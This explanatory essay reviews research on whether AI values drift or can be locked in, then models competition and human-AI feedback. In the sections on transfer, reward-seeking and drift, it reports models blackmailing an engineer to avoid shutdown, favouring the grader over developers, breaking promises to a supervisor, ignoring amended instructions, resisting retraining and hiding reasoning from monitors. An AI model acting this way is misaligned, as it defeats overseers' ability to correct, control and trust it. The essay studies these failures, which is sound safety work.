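A language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The model learns facts this way, and it also learns many kinds of character, because predicting what a nurse, a swindler or a fictional robot will write next requires some grasp of how each behaves.

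Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers and which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning, they give it tasks and strengthen the behavior that earns a high score from a grader, which is often an automatic program.

Every stage of training adjusts the same weights. The model's goals aren't stored in a separate file, so nobody can freeze them while the rest of the model keeps learning. Finnveden and his co-authors had roughly this kind of AI in mind when they proposed their remedies for drift.

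After training, developers usually freeze the weights, so millions of people can use the same model without altering it. But its behaviour also depends on its context, meaning the input it receives, such as the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any notes from earlier work. A model's apparent values can therefore change through further training or as its context grows. Restarting the model undoes only the changes caused by context.

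Researchers can't observe values directly in either case. They infer them from what a model writes or does in a test.

### How early values form, and how easily they move

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through the stages after pretraining. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

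Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' values, and it did so quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak in the first 9 per cent of the training. When the same model was trained instead on synthetic instructions, it became hardly any more neutral but 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration, even though the instructions were meant to teach it to carry out tasks.

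Preference training usually changed the models' stances less, though on climate change one method raised support by 27 points and another by 1. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they wrote pairs of answers that differed clearly in their values, preference training did change the models' stances. The early values had lasted because no later training opposed them, which is a much weaker kind of stability than lock-in requires.

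These are stances on survey questions, in models far smaller than the leading ones. Work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects, shows that larger models can change in more alarming ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the users had asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The model seems to have learned to act, even on other topics, like the sort of character who would secretly write bad code.

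Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. That is reassuring for anyone maintaining such a model, but it also means that a few hundred examples can change a model's values substantially.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that purely technological progress is unlikely to cause an AI's values to drift. That may be true of an AI that reads about new technology while its weights stay fixed. But an AI that learned engineering through further training could come to treat citizens differently, even if it never encountered a moral argument.

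Changes of this kind may at least leave evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences on the first few words of random text revealed what the training had been about. An institution that kept the original weights could make the same comparison whenever it retrained a guardian, but decades of training on thousands of subjects would probably leave traces that are harder to interpret.

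### Which lessons carry over

Founders would need their guardian to apply its values in situations that nobody trained it for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a problem of this kind in 2025, when its models and those of other companies were given fictional dilemmas and sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. The amounts are in tokens (short words or pieces of words).

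| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about *their* ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

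The advice resembled the test the least and needed the least material to work, but its quality mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When they skipped that step, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training.

Good scores on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

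Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining, so it continues a dramatic story about an AI the way such stories usually go. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the test, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

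Even after such training, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. The values seem to belong partly to a character that the model usually plays. Even if someone preserved that character perfectly, the model might still stop playing it in a strange enough situation, and many such situations would arise over a million years.

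The same researchers tested whether the improvements would survive reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already been trained on the constitution, and trained all four with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage over the fourth. However, this further training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the values being tested. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

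Lindsey (2026), at the same company, is gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* largely describes lessons that failed to generalize, which the team tried before finding some that did.

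Simpler systems show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The features that stood out most in training drove what the agents pursued later, and these need not be the features the trainers cared about.

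### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up. It can also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is pursuing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows what the grader rewards or what its developers want. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about what its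 developers want should act as the leadership wants in both cases.

The team applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
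| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. On 14 coding tests, later versions also leaned further towards whatever style they believed the grader liked. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run, so the training had specifically increased the grader's influence. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

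The increase was clearer on some tests than on others, and versions of o3 without safety training may differ from the one OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong user's course project from December 2026, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result suggests that a shift towards the grader is not inevitable.

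*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader will reward.

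A rough calculation shows how a habit that is rewarded in every environment can overtake a more common one that is rewarded in only a few. Suppose a model tries to guess the grader's wishes in one response in a million, and each training step that rewards this multiplies its odds by 1.01. If every environment rewards it, the habit will appear in half of all responses after about 1,400 steps. A cruder trick that starts out in one response in a hundred, but works in only one environment in a hundred, needs about 46,000 steps to become equally common, because its odds grow on only one step in a hundred.

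*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start. But starting points still matter, because training can also amplify tendencies that are already common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a "rich-get-richer" process, in which the model displays common tendencies more often and so earns more reward for them. Both papers use simple mathematical models, and how well these fit the largest systems is an open question.

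A guardian that had learned to please its grader would be stable, but not in a way that helped the founders. It would always want a high score, but its behaviour would depend on who or what was scoring it. If the grader disappeared, nobody could say what the guardian would do. A regime could try to lock in the grader instead, but then the founders' values would survive only as well as the grader could recognise them.

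Letting a model grade itself does not keep its values stable. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model on 2,400 questions, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. Zhong repeated this 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, varying only random chance and the wording of the request for a score. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human feelings, one talked like a party loyalist, and another learned to say that its answer deserved full marks. The model had always correctly identified itself as Qwen before training, but afterwards one version called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

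Zhong calls this a toy project, and a larger model with a firmer character might keep its values longer. It still illustrates a danger of letting a guardian's values develop under its own judgement. The model can judge each step acceptable, and sixty guardians that start out identical can still end up with sixty different sets of values.

### Drift over long tasks

A model with frozen weights can also stray from a goal during a single task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage an imaginary investment fund. The instructions gave each model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as complaints from investors about low profits. None of the messages told it to change its goal.

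The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing how much of the budget went to suitable shares with and without this pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions. Blunter instructions, which called the goal the model's "one and only", reduced drift in every model. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All four models drifted to some degree, apparently in part because models copy patterns in their own context more as it gets longer.

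Newer models drift much less on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini manage the fund for 30 steps, until it had drifted, and handed its records to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, most models identified what they should do and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

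A model's earlier actions could also keep it from adopting a new goal. In one experiment, models pursued profit for 15 steps before researchers changed their standing instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. If a guardian's values allow its founders to amend its instructions, ignoring an amendment is as much a failure as drifting from instructions that haven't changed.

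Menon and colleagues ran each condition only ten times. In a second setting, where models decided the order in which a hospital should see patients, inherited records had a quite different effect, so the results do not transfer neatly between tasks. But they show a weakness in any plan that relies on restarting a model. Agents that work for weeks usually save notes for their later selves, and some revise their own tools. If an agent writes down a bad decision and its reasons, a fresh copy that reads the notes regains part of the context that the restart erased, which puts it in the same position as the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini.

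The record of past rulings in *AGI and Lock-in* has the same weakness. The institution shows it to each new panel of judges, so one bad ruling could influence every later panel.

Judges on the same panel might also influence one another. Suppose that each of eleven judges has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong. If they decide independently, a majority will be wrong about 3 times in 100 million. But if each of the others has an even chance of following the first judge to go wrong, a majority will be wrong about one time in eight. These figures are only an illustration, and an institution could make its judges vote before they talk to one another. But *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the copies discuss each case, and discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

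### Developers keep revising the values

The developers of these models want to be able to change them, so none of the models is a failed attempt at lock-in. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on training language models, Anthropic's May 2023 constitution drew its principles from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for only a few high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Both companies wrote that capable models need to understand reasons and use judgement.

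For now, the 2026 constitution also gives priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have flaws in their values that they do not detect. A model that had fully adopted this priority would help its makers replace its other values. The definition of values used here includes any rule for revising them, so such a model could change a great deal without drifting, as long as it still accepted correction.

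Developers do not fully control their models' values, since researchers have found that some models act to keep their present values from being trained away. Still, companies have so far been able to change the values they train for every year or two, and each new model starts again from pretraining. This resembles a series of systems replacing one another more than a single system preserving its values indefinitely.

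### Frozen weights or continued learning

The experiments support two readings. The first is that today's models drift easily. A few thousand examples of bad code or a predecessor's records can change how they behave. If future AIs learn in similar ways, a civilisation of AIs that kept training would not keep its values just because it was software. This counts against the idea that lock-in would happen by default.

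On the second reading, the experiments support the reset strategy. The drift that Arike, Menon and their colleagues observed happened in context, while the weights stayed frozen, so restarting the model without notes would remove it. But freezing the weights also preserves faults, such as the difference between the answers a model gives as Claude and as itself.

Both readings can be right because they apply to different designs. The choice between them depends on whether a guardian with frozen weights could do its job. Language models can learn a good deal from what they read without any change to their weights, so an old model might cope with a new world if someone briefed it well. But the briefing would have to grow as the world changed, and the older models drifted most in long contexts.

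The institution could instead train new models for the difficult work and use the frozen original to grade them. But the o3 experiments suggest that models trained against a fixed grader may learn only to satisfy it, and the frozen grader could not be updated after a model fooled it. It would be safer to keep the original's grades out of training and use them only to accept or reject finished models. Even then, if the institution discarded each model the original rejected and trained another, it would, after enough attempts, be selecting for models that could pass the original's review.

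Reading the new models' intentions would help, and *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the hope that this will be possible. At present the easiest method is to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less revealing than that of its predecessor. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. It is uncertain whether those methods will keep up with the models.

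### From a few weeks to a million years

Each step in the fund experiment represents a quarter of a year, so ten runs of 30 steps without drift amount to 75 simulated years for each model. With no failures in that time, the results show with 95 per cent confidence only that the hazard rate is below about 4 per cent a year. That limit is nearly 60,000 times the rate that would give values an even chance of lasting a million years. The models may be far more stable than this, but the experiment is too short to show it.

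More runs would help, and AI is easier to test repeatedly than constitutions or dictators. If a guardian restarts every morning, its values only have to last a day at a time. As with an AI that rewrites itself daily, an even chance of lasting a million years requires a daily risk of fatal error no higher than about 2 in a billion. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 1.6 billion simulated days without such an error. An institution with enough computers could finish in a year by running 4.3 million simulated days each day.

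The calculation assumes that the test days resemble the real ones. Testers can simulate only situations they can think of, and the results from *Teaching Claude Why* show that good behaviour in familiar dilemmas can reveal little about behaviour in unfamiliar ones. A billion tests written in the first century might include nothing like the problems of the ten-thousandth century. The institution could keep adding tests as the world changed, but it would then learn about each new danger at about the time it faced it.

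The model may also recognise the tests. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through training partly because models that read about a grader's preferences in their instructions sometimes guessed they were being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what the graders would reward. If a guardian behaves well because it suspects a test, the founders learn almost nothing from further tests of the same kind about how it will act when it is certain that nobody is checking.

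## Models of competing and changing populations

A guardian that kept its values perfectly could still lose its influence if other beings outgrew it, conquered it or won over the people it governed. *AGI and Lock-in* deals with this danger by assuming a dominant institution with no rivals. Without that assumption, whether a set of values keeps guiding civilisation depends on how a whole population changes.

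### A world of competitors

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson (2018) describes the present world as the result of billions of years of competition to control the future. Species compete to fill later generations with organisms like themselves, while nations, religions and firms compete to make later cultures resemble them, and most competitors lose. Anyone who hopes to settle the values of the far future should therefore expect opponents who want different values to prevail.

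If competition rewards control of the future, it is odd that so few organisations plan for it. Investments have long earned much more than the rate of economic growth, so a patient organisation could buy future influence cheaply. A fund that earned 5 per cent a year and reinvested everything would multiply its share of an economy growing at 2 per cent about 330-fold in two centuries, yet hardly any organisations do this. Hanson considers three explanations: genes still determine how much people care about the future, people are bad at making long plans, or cultures have not yet found anyone they can trust to carry such plans out. He leans towards the last. *Long Views Are Coming* predicts that if competition goes on long enough, organisations that can plan far ahead will eventually dominate.

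Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. A single power with stable values might take over and forbid any departure from them, or competition in a stable world might keep favouring the "fittest" values until nearly everyone held them. Hanson doubts the first, partly because immortality does not guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs and cities can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He also doubts that one AI will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. But he warns that central powers strong enough to limit competition might stabilise values much sooner than competition would. He therefore disagrees with MacAskill mainly about how likely a takeover is, and less about whether a lasting central power could stop values changing.

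Karnofsky sorts long-run futures into three kinds:

- *Full discretionary lock-in.* A government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it chooses.
- *Predictable competitive dynamics.* Military competition continues, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings come to fill most of the galaxy.
- *True dynamism.* The future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people take deliberate steps to keep it that way.

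Predictable competition could produce value lock-in as defined here, since values would settle into a narrow range and stay there. But selection would determine those values, and what people wanted this century would make little difference. Founders who want to preserve a constitution need discretionary lock-in, in which people choose the values, so they have to escape selection.

### What slower growth costs

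Suppose two groups start out equal. One resets its AIs, reviews new ideas and avoids risky research to protect its values, and as a result its rival grows 1 per cent more each year. After 1,000 years the rival will be 1.01^1000, or about 20,000, times as large, and the careful group's share of the total will have fallen from half to about 1 part in 20,000.

A head start helps little. If the careful group begins with 99.9 per cent of all resources, it will have less than 5 per cent after 1,000 years. To lose no more than half its size relative to the rival over a million years, it must keep its yearly growth disadvantage below about 7 in 10 million. A hazard rate of the same size gives an even chance of lasting a million years, because relative size and the probability of survival both decline exponentially.

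The careful group might still be growing in absolute terms, but it would have locked in only its own values, not those of civilisation. How far it falls behind also depends on whether the cost is one-time or recurring. A group that spends a tenth of its wealth once, on a secure archive, will remain about a tenth behind, whereas a cost that slows its growth every year will put it further and further behind.

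Differences in growth also cannot last for ever. An economy that grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become 10^86 times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth must therefore almost stop long before a million years have passed. After that, a group's share would shrink only if others could take what it had.

### The race to the frontier

Before then, selection might have determined who owned everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlers spreading through space. Each colony grows at an "oasis" such as a star, then launches seeds towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to reach one keeps it.

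Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then produces *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If this ratio were above 1 at the leading edge, some settlers could accept slower growth to advance faster, for example by leaving each oasis earlier. Their descendants would then become the new leading edge. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1, at the highest speed the settlers can sustain. By then, the settlers grow greatly at each oasis but only enough to replace their enormous losses between oases. Settlers who stop to build something they value fall behind, whatever their founders intended.

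Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that the wave has travelled far enough for selection to take effect. He says these are not the only reasonable assumptions. *Space races* contrasts his short hops, which involve many generations, with long-range settlement, which involves few. Selection has much less effect over a few generations. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives some reason to expect long journeys, since it estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

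In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that the character of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they agree on rules for settling space and can enforce them, the selection in his model need not happen.

### What could stop selection

The simplest way to escape this competition is for one power to become dominant before it begins. Karnofsky suggests that whoever automates science first, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The winner could then grow slowly without being overtaken, because it could stop anyone else from growing faster. But it would have to keep doing so everywhere it had settled, and colonies many light-years away would be hard to supervise.

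Competing powers could also divide up the galaxy by treaty, or find that they could not take one another's territory. MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. In that case the first allocation could last indefinitely, whether settlers claimed systems on arrival or bought them at an auction. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers found new weapons. The advantage in space would be permanent only if it lasted until nobody could invent better weapons.

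A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether immortal beings with conflicting values would fight until natural selection took over. Strong defences would prevent that, but they wouldn't stop values from changing within each territory. Suppose a million star systems share the same values, and each has a 7 in 10 million chance per year of abandoning them. About one system will defect every year or two. How much damage this does depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is easier, each defector keeps only its own system, and about half of the systems still hold the original values after a million years. If attack is easier, a single aggressive defector might overrun the rest within a few centuries of the first settlement.

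A group could also keep its values from putting it at a disadvantage by waiting to act on them. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want from it, has reason to survive and gather resources first. Selection would then favour patient people regardless of their other values. He argues that selection worked differently in the past because animals do not plan this way and humans cannot copy their values into their children. Even a charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. If alignment worked, machines would remove that obstacle, because their makers could choose the machines' values.

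Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has applied the same idea to space. In his example, one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants only to expand. The first can send out probes almost as fast as its rival's, each carrying an extra instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. The instruction takes up so little room that it might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time its rival had travelled ten billion light-years, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Even that would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of ours puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end.

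This is a strong answer to the claim that competition must destroy every value except expansion. But it only accounts for how much having a goal slows a probe down, and leaves out the time spent protecting that goal. A probe that spent one year in a hundred checking its software for drift would lose far more than a trillionth of its speed.

Selection would also not preserve the postponed goal, because the patient civilisation behaves exactly like its rival during the race. If an error deleted the instruction about happy lives, the probe would travel just as fast and leave just as many descendants. The founders would have to rely entirely on error correction and whatever remedies they had for drift.

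### Would a stable state win in the end?

The comparison with a roulette wheel suggests that even a constantly changing civilisation must eventually enter a state it never leaves, which mathematicians call an absorbing state. Karnofsky adds that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a society that favoured it could establish it indefinitely within a few years.

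A model with two states shows how much this depends on the word "never". Let *a* be the yearly chance that an open civilisation becomes locked, and *b* the yearly chance that a locked one becomes open again. In the long run, entries and exits must balance. If *L* is the share of time that civilisation spends locked, then *a*(1 − *L*) = *bL*, so

*L* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

With an entry rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the results are:

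| Exit rate, *b* | Share of time locked | Average length of one lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 1 million years |
| 0 | 100% | For ever |

The argument for inevitability assumes the case in the last row. If *b* is 1 in 100, as it was for the autocracies in the historical record, civilisation is nearly always open, no matter how many rulers try to close it.

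Even the outcome in the third row would disappoint most founders. Civilisation would be locked for 99 per cent of a billion years, but it would pass through nearly a thousand separate lock-ins. If each began with a new struggle over values, the first would have no predictable effect on the last. The share of time locked depends on both rates, but how long a particular set of values lasts depends only on *b*, which is the hazard rate.

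In a better version of the argument, there are two kinds of lock-in. The common kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning each year and, once begun, a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year. The rare kind has only a 1 in a million chance of beginning, but a 1 in a billion chance of ending. In the long run, civilisation would spend 99.9 per cent of its time in the rare kind, because it would hardly ever leave it. But this version still assumes that at least one very durable arrangement is possible, which is what the feasibility premise asserts.

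The rare kind would also take about a million years to arrive. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* points out that by then, the values of a civilisation that preserved its goals might be very different from ours. It gives the example of medieval peasants, who might be horrified by modern sexual behaviour and irreligion. So even if lock-in is certain to happen eventually, people today could have little influence over which values get locked in. Long-termists need *a* to be high this century as well as *b* to be low afterwards.

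In *Directed Culture Trials*, a post on his blog, Hanson writes that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways for cultures to adapt without mass death and fragmentation. In the two-state model, this would mean that *b* stays well above zero, because a society that stops adapting eventually collapses. A guardian that could manage a changing world without changing its goals would be an exception, if anyone could build one.

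### Lock-in escape velocity

In MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, a government starts with ten secure years and doubles that period at each stage. The exit rate does not have to be tiny at the start. Whether the government lasts depends on how quickly the risk falls from one stage to the next. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance of failure in the first stage.

| Chance of failure in later stages | Survival through 20 stages | Survival for ever |
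|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | 0 |
| Falls to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the stage number) | 69% | 0 |
| Halves each time: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% |

Twenty stages last about 10.5 million years, so even the regime in the middle row is very durable. But a regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the failure chances of all its stages add up to a finite number. The sum is 20 per cent in the last row, while in the middle row it grows very slowly but without limit.

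Because each stage is twice as long as the last, halving the risk at each stage means cutting the risk per year by three quarters. The yearly risk starts at about 1 per cent and must fall to about 2 in a trillion by the seventeenth stage. Suppose the regime manages this for every danger except one, which it can't prevent and which has a 1 in 10 million chance of ending it each year. Nobody would notice this danger for thousands of years. But it alone would carry a 6 per cent risk in the seventeenth stage, which lasts 655,000 years, and about 41 per cent in the twentieth. So a regime reaches escape velocity only if the risk from every cause of failure keeps falling, including causes its rulers haven't thought of.

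A regime that survives might also end up with different values. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that entrenchment can deepen as well as last longer, as when a group first secures its own power and only later fixes particular laws or values. He hopes that people could use the same process for good, by agreeing to a one-month pause in AI development and then extending it when they saw that they needed more time to think. In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts observed that the government example assumes constant motives, whereas motives change throughout the hopeful version. But a government's motives could change too. Its leaders decide again at each stage what to entrench, and leaders who have ruled for 300 years may no longer want what they wanted at first, so their power could reach escape velocity even if their original values did not.

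### When people and AI learn from each other

Values might also become locked in without any ruler intending it. People learn from AI systems, and developers train new systems on what people write. This feedback loop might reinforce existing views until nobody changes their mind. Researchers have recently modelled this in two ways.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine one AI and *N* − 1 users trying to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them gets a new, noisy measurement of it. The users also learn the AI's current estimate, and the AI learns theirs. "Confidence" here means precision, which is higher when an estimate has a smaller margin of error. It changes as follows:

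- a user's confidence = the user's own evidence so far + λ₂ × the AI's last confidence
- the AI's confidence = its own evidence so far + λ₁ × the sum of the users' last confidences

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. The mistake is that everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. A user's opinion goes to the AI, comes back as the AI's opinion and makes the user more confident in it. If

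(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

each round trip returns more confidence than it started with. Recycled confidence then grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only in a straight line. Early errors swamp all later measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens as soon as each side gives the other more than a tenth of the weight it gives itself. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer.

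The paper calls this lock-in irreversible, but it lasts only as long as the trust does. If the product is 1.1 for 200 steps, the recycled confidence grows about 14,000-fold. If people then become slightly more sceptical and the product falls to 0.9, the same equations imply that the excess will fade in about 180 steps. The users still have their own measurements, so they will eventually reach the right answer. The error would be permanent only if something stopped people from losing trust in the AI.

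The model also concerns a factual question, and people's errors about facts can be corrected in a way that their values may not be. Qiu and colleagues came closer to modelling values with a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulation introduced no new evidence, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

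Their evidence from real users is weaker. They studied about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three model updates, as the feedback theory predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures changed in the same direction, but only two results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as early-stage. Also, people who raise a narrower range of topics with a chatbot may still be as willing to change their minds as before.

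The other model deals with values directly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person an AI assistant that learns what its user values and, in doing so, pulls the user back towards those values. *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would work best in present conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the rates of change are

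d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how fast users adapt to their surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If conditions change at a steady speed, users eventually lag behind them by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps. A stronger pull always lengthens this lag.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider what happens if society's institutions adjust to what people value, at a rate κ. Slow-changing users then hold back the institutions, which in turn give the users less reason to change. The paper calls this double stagnation. The speed of social change falls to

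1/(1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ))

of what it would be if institutions ignored people's values. The table uses the paper's default settings of λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, and supposes that κ is also 0.05.

| Pull of the assistant, α | Users' delay when conditions change steadily | Speed of change when institutions follow users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 20 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 1/7 |

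These effects are large, but they delay change rather than lock values in. In the first case, users' values eventually move exactly as fast as they would without AI, but with a lag. After a sudden shock, users always catch up. One of the paper's simulations ends 120 steps after the shock, when a population with α at 0.5 still appears trapped in outdated values. By the equations above, about 37 per cent of the gap would remain at that point, but only 1 per cent after roughly 600 steps.

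The model's population is fixed, with no births or deaths, and the paper says "long-term" should mean within a generation. No user or assistant multiplies faster than another, so the model leaves out the selection that worries Hanson.

Social change stops completely in the formula only if λ is zero, meaning the assistant never updates its picture of what people value. If institutions also follow their citizens, everyone's values then settle close to the ones the assistant first recorded, even though outside conditions keep pushing them to change. This is genuine lock-in without police or an army, but it requires that the assistant never revise its picture and that people never stop listening to it.
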